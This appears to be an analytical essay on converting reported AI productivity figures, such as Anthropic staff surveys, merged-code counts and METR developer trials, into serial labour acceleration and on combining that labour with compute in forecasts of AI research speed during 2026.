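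These results come from a model. Liang didn't measure ν in any company, and the simulations in the paper only confirm that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. Human effort is proportional to the size of the task largely because Liang assumes that each decision takes a fixed amount of effort and that a fixed share of decisions are novel. In practice, one instruction can settle many later decisions. An agent that learned during a task would also need less and less guidance, and Liang considers this the most likely way for the model to fail. Automatic tests reduce human effort too. In one version of the model with ν = 0.3, effort per decision falls from 0.37 units when nothing can be checked automatically to 0.08 when everything can. Coding is easier to check automatically than the choice of research directions, so human review should limit coding speed less than it limits research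 as a whole.

The model doesn't cover AIs that set their own goals and need no human specification. It also leaves out physical delays, which Liang treats as an additional limit.

As long as people check an agent's work, its reliability affects how much a faster agent speeds up the whole job. Liang calculates how many steps an agent can take between checks while keeping at least an 80% chance that each stretch contains no errors. An agent that gets 99% of steps right can take 22, and one that gets 99.9% right can take 223. Suppose each step takes a minute and each check takes a person five minutes, during which the agent waits. Running the first agent 14 times as fast makes the whole job only 4.1 times as fast, because the agent has to stop for a check after every minute and a half of work. With the second agent, the same increase makes the job 10.9 times as fast.

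## Converting reported AI productivity gains into serial labour

To apply the conversion to a real company, a forecaster needs to know how much labour AI already adds there. Companies don't publish that number, but they do publish staff surveys, line counts and the share of code that AI writes, each of which needs a different conversion. Anthropic's figures include a fourfold gain in a survey of its staff and an eightfold rise in the amount of code its engineers produced, which shows how much the conversion matters.

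### The fourfold gain in Anthropic's survey

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports a survey of technical staff on how much more productive they were with the model than with no AI at all. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about fourfold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from later that year, describes what seems to be the same survey. In March, 130 people from across the company's research teams took part, and the median respondent put their output at about four times what it would have been without AI. Respondents were supposed to count only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway.

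That condition excludes projects that people took up only because AI had reduced the work they required. But "output" is still undefined, so a respondent could have meant several things by it.

| What a respondent might have meant by 4x | Serial labour acceleration | Parallel labour acceleration at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is as useful to the company as everyone working four times as fast | 4 | 16 |
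| AI is as useful to the company as four times the staff | 2 | 4 |
| Tasks that used to fill half the week go four times as fast, and the rest go no faster | 1.6 | 2.6 |

The serial figure in the second row depends on λ. It would be 2.6 at λ = 0.7 and 1.7 at λ = 0.4.

Respondents may also have meant current work acceleration, which counts extra tests and analyses at the full time they would take by hand. For example, a researcher might spend 24 hours of a 40-hour week on work that AI doesn't speed up, and 16 hours directing AI on work that would take 136 hours by hand. All of this would take 160 hours without AI, so the current work acceleration is 4. If the AI-assisted work is only as useful as 38 hours of ordinary work, the week is worth 62 ordinary hours, and the serial labour acceleration is 62/40, or 1.55.

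The hours in that example are invented, but Greenblatt did estimate the serial labour acceleration at Anthropic in April at about 1.55 for all work. In the same post for Redwood Research, he estimated about 1.75 for research engineering alone. He had low confidence in both numbers and did not derive them from data. He thought that reasonably well-informed Anthropic employees who had considered the question in detail would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. If the true serial figure had been 4, his median date for the Automated Coder would have moved from four years away to about 1.3 years away.

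Anthropic also expected the true gain to be somewhat lower than 4, partly because many respondents might not have thought carefully about the question. In another survey, only one of 18 participants thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Staff reported weaknesses that included research taste and managing ambiguous, week-long tasks. In the first weeks, staff had also claimed that the model had made several major research contributions by itself. Anthropic followed up on these claims and found that the contributions were real, but smaller than or different from what people had first thought.

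Another of Anthropic's statements is hard to reconcile with a serial reading. The company estimated that doubling the overall pace of its AI progress would take an uplift of about 40x, roughly ten times what it observed. Greenblatt thought a serial labour acceleration of about 5x would be enough. The two estimates are much closer if the survey figure is parallel, because at λ = 0.5 a parallel 40x is equivalent to a serial 6.3x. Anthropic has not said that it meant a parallel uplift, and the near-agreement may be a coincidence.

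Even if a survey measured each person's productivity gain perfectly, the right way to average those gains would depend on how the work can be divided. Suppose AI makes one engineer eight times as productive and another twice as productive. The geometric mean of their gains is four. If the two can divide their work freely, they now do the work of ten people instead of two, a fivefold gain. If their project needs equal amounts of work from each and they can't swap tasks, it goes only twice as fast.

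Later surveys gave higher numbers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with access to the company's most capable internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI, about double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The 12x figure came from informal Slack polls that METR used in its autumn 2026 investigation of Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the answers very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and an individual's gain isn't the same as the whole company's. The rise from 4 to 12 is some evidence that AI became more useful during the year, but 12 should not be used as a speed in the conversion formula.

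### Estimating serial labour from code output

Line counts don't depend on people's opinions of their own productivity, but they cover only part of the job. In mid-2026 Kwa worked out what the eightfold rise in merged code (code that engineers add to the company's shared codebase) would imply for a researcher's whole output. He divided research into coding and everything else, such as thinking, running experiments and talking to colleagues, and combined the two with a formula that economists call a Cobb-Douglas function:

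research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β (beta) is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If AI increases code output by a factor of M and doesn't help with anything else, then

serial labour acceleration = M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the result is 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83, so AI would be as useful as having every researcher do everything 2.83 times as fast.

The exponent of 0.5 is the share of time spent coding and is unrelated to the λ of 0.5 in earlier examples, which represents crowding. Kwa's result is already a serial figure because it compares what each researcher gets done with and without AI, so taking the square root again to allow for crowding would wrongly give 1.68. M already reflects the time that engineers lose waiting for each other, but line counts don't account for duplicated work, which is also a limitation of the open-source studies.

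Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, but he had substantial doubts about it. The choice has a large effect. An eightfold rise in code gives a serial acceleration of 1.87 if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, and 4.29 if they spent 70%.

### Why substitution hardly matters at eightfold

The Cobb-Douglas formula also assumes a particular degree of substitution between code and other work. More code might be of little use without more thinking about what to test, or it might replace some of that thinking, as when a team tries every option instead of arguing about which is best. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily code and other work can replace each other. The AI Futures Model uses ρ for the same purpose, where ρ = 1 − 1/σ. At σ = 0, code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions, like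 left and right shoes. At σ = 1, the result is the Cobb-Douglas formula, and higher values mean easier replacement.

Let g be the coding uplift, meaning how many times as much code a researcher now produces per hour of coding, and let U be the serial labour acceleration for the whole job. If researchers divide their time in the most useful way both before and after AI arrives, Kwa's equations are

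U = (β × g^(σ − 1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ − 1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

Only M has been published, but the two equations together give g and U for any assumed σ. With β = 0.5 and σ = 2, for example, the first equation becomes U = (g + 1)/2 and the second becomes M = g²/U. Setting M to 8 gives g = 4.8 and U = 2.91. Kwa's results for a range of σ follow.

| σ | Coding uplift (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Serial labour acceleration (U) |
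|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 0.7 | 12.5 | 32% | 2.80 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 70% | 2.86 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The final column barely changes because two effects nearly cancel. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers should move time out of coding. To produce eight times as much code in so few hours, they must be coding enormously faster, which frees a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they should spend most of their time coding. A much smaller uplift would then explain the eightfold output, but each extra line is worth more.

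A forecaster could test the assumption by using the third column to read off σ, if Anthropic published what share of their time its researchers now spend coding. Kwa rules out values well below 0.5 on these grounds. At σ = 0.3, researchers would spend only 3.5% of their time coding and would be 114 times as fast at it. At σ = 0, useful code could at most double, because code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions, and researchers who gave up coding entirely would only double their other work.

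This argument assumes that researchers don't waste their time. Someone who believes that other work strictly limits research could conclude from the same eightfold rise that people are writing a lot of code that doesn't help, and the equations can't rule this out.

Kwa's method gives a fairly robust figure for the whole job but not for coding alone, where the gain in the table ranges from 4.8 to 23.3. A model such as the AI Futures Model requires the coding figure as an input.

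### Wordier, less useful and less important code

All these results treat a line of code written in 2026 as equal to one written in 2024. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, and Kwa considers three reasons why.

Code written with AI may take more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial with open-source developers, ten people completed some tasks with AI and others without it. They added 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI (95% confidence interval). Kwa's central value is 1.83, which he calls sketchy. Dividing an 8-fold rise in code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise, and the square root of that is 2.1.

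Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than a factor of two. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and the later models don't seem to be much wordier, so the rise from 2.5 to 8 should mostly be additional code rather than wordier code. He allows that code could become more bloated once researchers stop reading it.

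People also write code that is barely useful. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were evidently worth having, but they shouldn't count as four years of labour because nobody was willing to spend four years on them.

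Kwa gives a lower limit for the value of such work. Suppose AI lets someone finish in one hour a job that would take 25 hours by hand. If they choose to spend that hour on the job rather than on core work, the result must be worth at least one hour of core work. Each hour the job would have taken by hand is therefore worth at least 1/25, or 0.04, of an hour of core work. The limit holds only if people choose sensibly, and Kwa concedes that some may write code with AI because it is fun.

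Finally, AI may speed up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. Kwa treats these as two kinds of code that can't easily replace each other, and assumes that the uplift for high-stakes code is only the cube root of the uplift for low-stakes code. If each kind used to take half of coding time, the eightfold rise implies an uplift of 22.6 for low-stakes code and 2.8 for high-stakes code. Researchers then produce about 12 times as much low-stakes code and four times as much high-stakes code. Together these are worth as much as a 6.2-fold increase in the old mixture, which gives a serial labour acceleration of 2.49. Raising the low-stakes share of coding time from 30% to 90% lowers the acceleration from 2.66 to 2.33. When Kwa also divides the eightfold rise by 1.83 to account for wordiness, the range falls to between 1.84 and 2.08.

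Overall, he thinks coding agents alone probably gave Anthropic's researchers a serial acceleration of more than 2, with about 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. He adds that AI probably helps with other work too. If it made that work 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, thought Kwa relied too heavily on a single measure. Rush suggested that the code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. Those adjustments would reduce the eightfold rise to about 2.7, whose square root, 1.6, is almost the same as Greenblatt's estimate from April. A serial labour acceleration of 1.5 to 2.5 therefore seems reasonable for Anthropic in the spring of 2026. Most of the disagreement within that range is about how much of the new code is useful, and Anthropic could narrow that range by having people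 or models judge the usefulness of a sample of old and new code.

### Why the method fails at 45-fold

Anthropic gave a far larger number in the filing for its stock-market listing. Its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Taking the square root of 45 would give a serial labour acceleration of about 6.7.

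That would be a mistake, because the cancellation that made Kwa's estimate robust no longer works. He gives an approximation for how the result changes as σ moves away from 1:

change in ln U ≈ β(1 − β) × ((ln M)²/2 − ln M) × (σ − 1)

The middle bracket is zero when ln M = 2, or M = e² ≈ 7.4. Anthropic's eightfold figure happens to be very close to that. With β = 0.5, raising σ by 1 changes ln U by only 0.02 at M = 8, but by 0.86 at M = 45. The approximation is rough for changes that large, so this table uses the exact equations.

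| σ | Serial acceleration from 8 times the code | Serial acceleration from 45 times the code | Share of time spent coding at 45 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 3.7 | 4% |
| 0.7 | 2.80 | 4.9 | 19% |
| 1 | 2.83 | 6.7 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 2.86 | 9.6 | 84% |
| 2 | 2.91 | 12.2 | 96% |

An assumption that changed the earlier estimate by a few per cent changes this one more than threefold. Data on how engineers spend their time would greatly narrow the range, though someone would have to decide whether directing and reviewing an AI's work counts as coding.

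The corrections also matter more. If Rush's threefold discount still applied, the 45 would become 15, and the serial acceleration would be between 3.2 and 4.7 for σ between 0.5 and 2. But there is no good reason to think the discount stayed the same. Engineers presumably wrote the most useful code first, so a larger share of the latest lines is probably barely useful.

The 8 and the 45 may not measure the same thing. The earlier figure counted lines merged into the codebase per active contributor, which Kwa says meant anyone who had written code there in the past twelve months. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing doesn't define a "contribution", which could be a line, a change or a set of changes, or make clear how much of the code goes into use without human editing. The filing also divides by the number of engineers,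 so the ratio will overstate what each engineer produces if the total includes code from people in other jobs who have started programming with AI. The reported figure rose from 2.5 to 5.8 to 8, then jumped to 45 the next quarter. A change of definition might help explain that jump, although the company also had better models by then.

The amount of AI a company uses is an even worse guide. Business Standard reports that Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, rose more than 250-fold between January and September. Code per engineer rose only about eightfold between the first and third quarters, if the two figures are comparable. Much of the extra use probably went into other work, such as running experiments and generating training data.

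### What developer studies add

A randomised trial can in principle measure productivity without relying on self-assessment or line counts. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract of one that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked through 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers estimated afterwards that it had cut the time per task by 20%.

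Those developers used Claude 3.5 and 3.7, so their slowdown is not evidence about present models. The error in their estimates is still relevant, though. They believed they were working 1.25 times as fast with AI but were actually working 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by a factor of 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overstated theirs by the same factor, their reported 4x was really 2.7x. The bias could easily be smaller among people who use AI all day, or larger when they have to remember how fast they worked without AI long ago.

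METR (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but more developers were unwilling to do half of their work without AI, even at $50 an hour, so the people who expected most from AI were missing from the study. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, which excluded the tasks with the largest expected gains as well. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. The measured uplift was between 1.04x and 1.2x, and METR believes that selection biased it downwards.

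Developers' reluctance to work without AI is evidence that AI helps them, though it doesn't show by how much. A trial that randomised whole weeks or teams, rather than single tasks, would be closer to what a forecaster wants, but it would be even harder to recruit for.

In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked people separately about speed and value. The median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the question. This is about what Kwa's formula would give if coding used to take half of people's time and became three times as fast, since their total output would then rise by a factor of √3, or about 1.7.

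Respondents remembered a value gain of 1.3x for March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026 and expected 2.5x for March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they had the earlier trial in mind, which suggests that knowing about the bias lowers people's estimates. Of these measures, the value question is the closest to serial labour acceleration, since someone whose work has doubled in value is roughly as useful as they would be at double speed.

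A small survey with a vague question deserves little weight. METR (2026) reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, its coarse questions and their framing. Greenblatt proposes questioning people who definitely understand the difference between the kinds of uplift, even if they aren't a representative sample. He would prefer an outside organisation to do this in the same way at every AI company.

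### Are the AI Futures Project's uplift figures parallel?

In September 2026 the AI Futures Project began using coding uplift as its preferred way of forecasting the Automated Coder. The simplest version of the method assumes that the excess of uplift over 1 doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that uplift was 2x at the time, that the excess doubled every five months, and that the Automated Coder would correspond to 20x. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If the Automated Coder instead corresponds to 32x, the full model's median, it would take about 25 months.

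The full model treats coding uplift as an increase in parallel labour, so at λ = 0.5 the present 2x uplift is equivalent to a serial uplift of only 1.4x, and a 20x uplift to a serial uplift of 4.5x.

The 2x makes more sense as a serial figure, even though the model treats it as parallel, because most of the evidence behind it is serial. Kokotajlo describes it as a speed-up and based it on METR's trial, which timed individual tasks, Anthropic's fourfold survey result, and a private estimate by Greenblatt that AI had raised AI research labour as a whole by 1.7x. Greenblatt's published estimates of overall gains are serial. If half of research time goes on coding and AI helps with nothing else, an overall serial gain of 1.7x requires a serial coding uplift of 2.9x or a parallel one of 8.4x. Under the same assumptions, a parallel coding uplift of 2x would produce an overall gain of only 1.2x.

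This could affect the forecast by several months. A serial 2x is a parallel 4x, so the excess over 1 would only have to grow from 3 to 19, which would take 13 months instead of 21 at the same rate. The rate would also need a new estimate, because the excess doubles at different speeds in serial and parallel units.

The estimates of that rate are also shaky because they rest on two figures averaged in different ways and on forecasters' judgment. The AI Futures Project compared an early figure of 1.25x, the median answer from some of Anthropic's heaviest users of its coding tool, with the geometric mean of 4x for Mythos Preview seven months later. The excess over 1x rose 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of the usual trend, and Kokotajlo used five months, partly deferring to colleagues who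 felt growth was slower.

They argue that a bias in the surveys matters little here unless it grew over time, but even a constant bias can distort the growth of the excess over 1. If staff had always overstated their productivity by a tenth, the true values would have been 1.14x and 3.64x, and the excess would have grown 19-fold rather than 12-fold. If they had overstated it by half, as the developers in METR's trial did, the first value would have been below 1, leaving no initial excess from which to measure growth.

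### A checklist of common errors

Before entering a published figure into the conversion formula, it is worth checking for these mistakes:

- Using a gain in coding as though it applied to the whole job, or the reverse. An overall serial gain of 2x can require a coding gain of 4x.
- Leaving out whether the figure is serial or parallel.
- Applying λ to a result that is already serial, such as Kwa's 2.83.
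- Counting new work at the number of hours it would have taken by hand, when nobody would have done it by hand.
- Multiplying the survey result by the rise in code. Both measure the same gain, so their product counts it twice.
- Forgetting the baseline. A gain relative to having no AI is larger than one relative to last year's model.
- Mixing up hiring and AI. Anthropic grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, and figures per engineer leave this out. If its technical staff grew in proportion, hiring multiplied serial labour by another 2.4 at λ = 0.5.

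## Combining serial labour with computing power

A company whose serial labour doubles won't do research twice as fast unless its experiment compute grows as well. Suppose its coders write 100 experiments a month and its chips can run exactly 100. If the coders become twice as fast, they can write 200, but the chips still run only 100. The extra labour still helps. If bugs used to spoil 20 runs a month, the coders now have time to test their programs properly, which raises the number of useful results from 80 to 100, a gain of 25%. Once the bugs are gone, the coders have to look for other savings, such as making each program run faster so that more fit on the same chips.

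Forecasters use two formulas to estimate the gain. Both start from serial labour, so the penalty for team size has to come first.

### Multiplying labour by compute

Greenblatt's formula, from the Redwood Research post on Anthropic's survey, is

research speed = (serial labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

Each quantity is a multiple of its baseline value. This is a Cobb-Douglas function, like the one Kwa used to combine code with other work. The exponents add up to 1, so a company that multiplies both inputs by X does research X times as fast.

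If compute stays fixed, doubling serial labour makes research 1.46 times as fast. Doubling the number of coders at λ = 0.5 raises serial labour by a factor of 1.41, which makes research only 1.21 times as fast. Doubling compute while labour stays fixed makes research 1.37 times as fast.

Greenblatt chose the exponents by judgement. He also finds it somewhat plausible that they are 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute, or the reverse. Doubling serial labour would then speed up research by a factor of 1.62 in the first case and 1.23 in the second. He trusts a formula of this kind for increases of less than about 30-fold, and thinks it could be quite wrong for larger ones.

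The labour exponent of 0.10 to 0.35 in METR's simpler timelines model applies to parallel labour. Dividing it by a λ of 0.5 gives a serial exponent of 0.2 to 0.7, close to Greenblatt's range.

AI coders need chips too, which a company may have to take from its experiments. If it moves a fifth of its experiment compute to running AI coders, the compute term falls to 0.8^0.45, or 0.90. Serial labour then has to rise by 20% to make up for the loss.

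### A formula with a ceiling

The AI Futures Model uses a constant elasticity of substitution function, the same type of formula that it uses to combine coding tasks:

experiment throughput = (w × C^ρ + (1 − w) × S^ρ)^(1/ρ)

S is serial coding labour, C is experiment compute raised to the power 0.65, and w is the weight on compute. The default ρ is about −0.155. At ρ = 0 the formula would multiply labour and compute, as Greenblatt's version does, so the default makes them only slightly harder to substitute for each other than multiplication would.

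Any negative ρ puts a limit on what coding labour can do alone. As S grows, S^ρ shrinks towards zero, and with compute fixed at its baseline of 1 the throughput approaches

cap = w^(1/ρ)

The AI Futures Project's 90% range for this cap is 2 to 201. The cap applies when coding labour is unlimited, which has never been the case at any company.

With an illustrative cap of 15, rearranging the formula gives w = 15^(−0.155), or about 0.66. If serial labour doubles, S^ρ falls to 0.898 and the sum inside the brackets to 0.965. Raising that sum to the power 1/ρ, about −6.45, gives a throughput of 1.26. If the company instead doubles its headcount at λ = 0.5, S is 1.41 and throughput rises by a factor of only 1.12.

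The model multiplies throughput by research taste to get research speed, so these are also the gains in research speed if taste stays the same. The table compares them with the gains from Greenblatt's formula. The table's 100-fold row is outside the range in which he trusts his exponents.

| Serial labour | Greenblatt's formula | AI Futures formula, cap of 2 | AI Futures formula, cap of 15 | AI Futures formula, cap of 201 |
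|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 | 1.07 | 1.26 | 1.46 |
| 4 | 2.14 | 1.14 | 1.56 | 2.10 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 1.22 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 12.6 | 1.41 | 3.5 | 8.8 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 2 | 15 | 201 |

Throughput approaches the cap very slowly as serial labour increases. With a cap of 15, a hundredfold increase in serial labour raises throughput to 3.5 times its starting level, and a millionfold increase raises it to only about 10 times. A forecaster who cites this cap to say that coding automation "could speed up research 15 times" is assuming more labour than any company will have.

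The cap also rises when the company buys more chips. Ten times the experiment compute multiplies it by 10^0.65, or about 4.5, so a cap of 15 becomes 67.

The exponent of 0.65 discounts extra chips much as λ discounts extra coders, since more chips don't make any one experiment finish sooner. As a result, doubling both serial labour and chips multiplies throughput by 1.70 in the example, compared with exactly 2 under Greenblatt's formula.

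### How far labour can replace compute

In the note on METR's simpler model, Kwa reports asking Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project why the project's model doesn't multiply labour and compute, given that the plausible range for ρ includes zero. Lifland answered that multiplication would allow infinite progress from infinite compute and a constant amount of labour, which is implausible.

Kwa isn't so sure. With infinite compute, he guesses, developers would reach superintelligence in days or weeks, and it might then find algorithms in months that would take humans billions of years with today's compute. More practically, he replies that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period he forecasts, too little for the choice of formula to affect the results much.

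The arithmetic mostly supports the practical reply. If labour and compute have equal weight, doubling serial labour speeds up research by a factor of 1.41 by multiplication and 1.40 with ρ = −0.155. For a hundredfold increase, the factors are 10 and 6.7. Most of the gap between Greenblatt's column and the column for a cap of 15 therefore comes from the weight on compute (0.66 in one, 0.45 in the other), and the shape of the curve adds to it only at large increases. At the scale of today's gains, disagreements about the "compute bottleneck" are mainly about how much weight to give compute.

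Whitfill and Wu tried to replace such judgements with data. They collected figures on staff, wages, computing power and its price at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company readily switches to whichever input has become cheaper, the two can replace each other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, again measures this, here between labour and computing power. The AI Futures Model's ρ of −0.155 is equivalent to a σ of 0.87.

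They got opposite answers from two measures of compute. When they measured it by the raw number of calculations, σ was 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute. When they measured it by the number of experiments a company could run on models near the size of its leading ones, σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would be useless without extra experiments.

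The answers differ because raw compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while experiments at the size of the leading models became more expensive as those models grew. In both cases, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. That growing share suggests that compute can substitute for labour if its price was falling, but that labour cannot replace compute if its price was rising.

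Which version is right depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. In an example from the paper, a company has as much research compute as it used to train its leading model. It can run one experiment at full size or 1,000 at a thousandth of the size, but the small ones are useful only if their results carry over to the larger model. Researchers skilled enough to tell which small results will carry over can in effect replace compute with labour, unless every idea needs a test at close to full size.

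The data are weak evidence. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for the split between research and training compute only for OpenAI in 2024 (1 to 3), and they applied it to every company in every year. That assumption fixes the number of near-full-size experiments, which is awkward when the aim is to estimate how companies respond to the price of such experiments. The paper also treats all labour as alike and measures it by headcount, so even a sound estimate wouldn't show to what extent faster or more skilled workers could replace compute.

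For gains of up to about tenfold, Greenblatt's formula with a labour exponent between 0.3 and 0.7 covers most of the disagreement. The example with a cap of 15 is at the bottom of that range, because a tenfold gain speeds up research by a factor of 2.0, the same as with an exponent of 0.3. A cap near 2 would fall well below the range and would mean that research is already so short of chips that unlimited free coding could only double its pace.

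### From research speed to overall AI progress

AI also improves because companies train models with more computing power, and faster coders don't directly speed that up. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and a third to larger training runs, which gives

overall progress = 2/3 × research speed + 1/3

The formula adds the two parts because each contributes a number of doublings a year. Suppose better software doubles what a company gets out of its chips twice a year, and the computing power in its largest training run doubles once a year, for a total of three doublings. If research goes twice as fast, software contributes four doublings and training compute still contributes one, so the company gets five doublings a year instead of three, or 1.67 times as many.

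If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring of 2026 were serial, it would raise research speed to about 2.15 times its old level and overall progress to about 1.75 times. Greenblatt estimated the gain in serial labour at the time as 1.55 times, which implies that research was 1.27 times as fast and overall progress 1.18 times as fast.

Kwa applies the same formula to a serial gain of 2.83 and gets 1.77 for research speed, which is equivalent to about 1.5 for overall progress. The 1.77 is easy to confuse with Greenblatt's 1.75, which is for overall progress.

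### Why "2x progress" takes 3.5x, 5.3x, 8x or 40x the labour

Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of its AI progress as a warning threshold, so several people have estimated how much labour would produce one. Kwa estimates a serial gain of about 3.5, and Greenblatt about 5.3. Both use the same exponents, but Greenblatt's figure is higher because it is for doubling the pace of overall progress, not just research speed. With a third of progress coming from training runs that don't speed up, research has to go 2.5 times as fast to double the overall pace.

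Both answers are sensitive to the exponent on labour.

| Exponent on serial labour | Serial gain that doubles research speed | Serial gain that doubles overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

They are also sensitive to the share of progress that comes from larger training runs. If that share were half instead of a third, the 5.3 would become 7.4.

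Greenblatt understands the AI Futures Model to require a serial gain of about 8 to double overall progress, but he doesn't show the calculation. With his two-thirds share for algorithms and no change in research taste, the AI Futures formula gives 8 when the cap is about 70, and 23 with the illustrative cap of 15. The full model also lets AI improve research taste, which would reduce the coding labour required.

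Anthropic's own estimate is that doubling overall progress would take a gain of about 40x. If that were a serial gain, Greenblatt's formula would make overall progress 5.4 times as fast, though 40x is beyond the range in which he trusts the formula. For a serial gain of 40x to only double progress, the exponent on serial labour would have to be about 0.25, a little below the lowest value he considers plausible. If the 40x is a parallel gain, it is equivalent to a serial gain of 6.3x, and the formula makes overall progress 2.2 times as fast. Anthropic hasn't published its method, so it may also have used a formula in which compute matters more.

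### Anthropic's measured pace in 2026

By November, an outside estimate of the pace was available in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on internal company data and about 15 interviews with key staff. The public version leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to redact it. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up might help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of the conclusions and added that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

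METR concludes that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the assessment and describes the best public evidence as an index of benchmark scores that has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7 times. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

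METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. According to Infobae, it attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

Running the formulas backwards from these numbers gives the implied gain in serial labour. If overall progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times what it was. That requires research to run 2.2 times as fast, which in Greenblatt's formula, with an exponent of 0.55 on labour, takes a serial labour gain of 4.2. An exponent of 0.7 gives a gain of 3.1, and an exponent of 0.3 gives 14. The AI Futures formula with a cap of 15 also gives 14. Even with the exponent held at 0.55, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the pace gives serial labour gains from 1.7 to 9.3.

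These gains are relative to 2024 and most of 2025, when Anthropic's staff already had some help from AI, so the gains relative to no AI at all would be larger.

METR's confident statement is about training compute, and a company that gave its researchers more chips for experiments would also speed up without any gain in labour. Kwa says compute is tripling every year, which at an exponent of 0.45 multiplies research effort by about 1.6 each year. In his example, compute grows eightfold over two years while serial labour reaches 3.5 times its old level. Together these multiply research effort by 5.1, with AI labour contributing a factor of 2.

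Some of that growth only offsets ideas getting harder to find, and a company that does two years' research in one faces two years' added difficulty with only one year's new chips. Suppose the yearly factor of 1.6 from compute used to be just enough to keep research speed steady. To hold research at double speed for a whole year, AI labour would have to contribute a factor of 3.2 by the end of it instead of 2. In Greenblatt's formula, that takes a serial gain of more than 8, compared with 3.5 at the start. His formula gives the speed at one moment, whereas METR measured progress over a year.

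The benchmark index may not track research progress closely either. METR notes that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, which could exaggerate the real improvement. It also notes that the pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A change in training methods that suits easily checked tasks would raise the index faster without making any coder more productive.

According to The Indian Express, staff reported a twelvefold gain in the Slack polls. That gain would make overall progress about 3 times as fast if it were serial, or 1.65 times as fast if it were parallel with λ = 0.5. The parallel result is much closer to the 1.8 that METR's figures imply for AI's contribution, which slightly favours the parallel reading, but the polls are too rough and the baselines too different to rely on the match.

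### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's position on its own threshold changed during 2026. In April it said the acceleration due to AI was well short of a sustained doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the early warning threshold, but agreed with the company that their catastrophic risks were low. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, read the November assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

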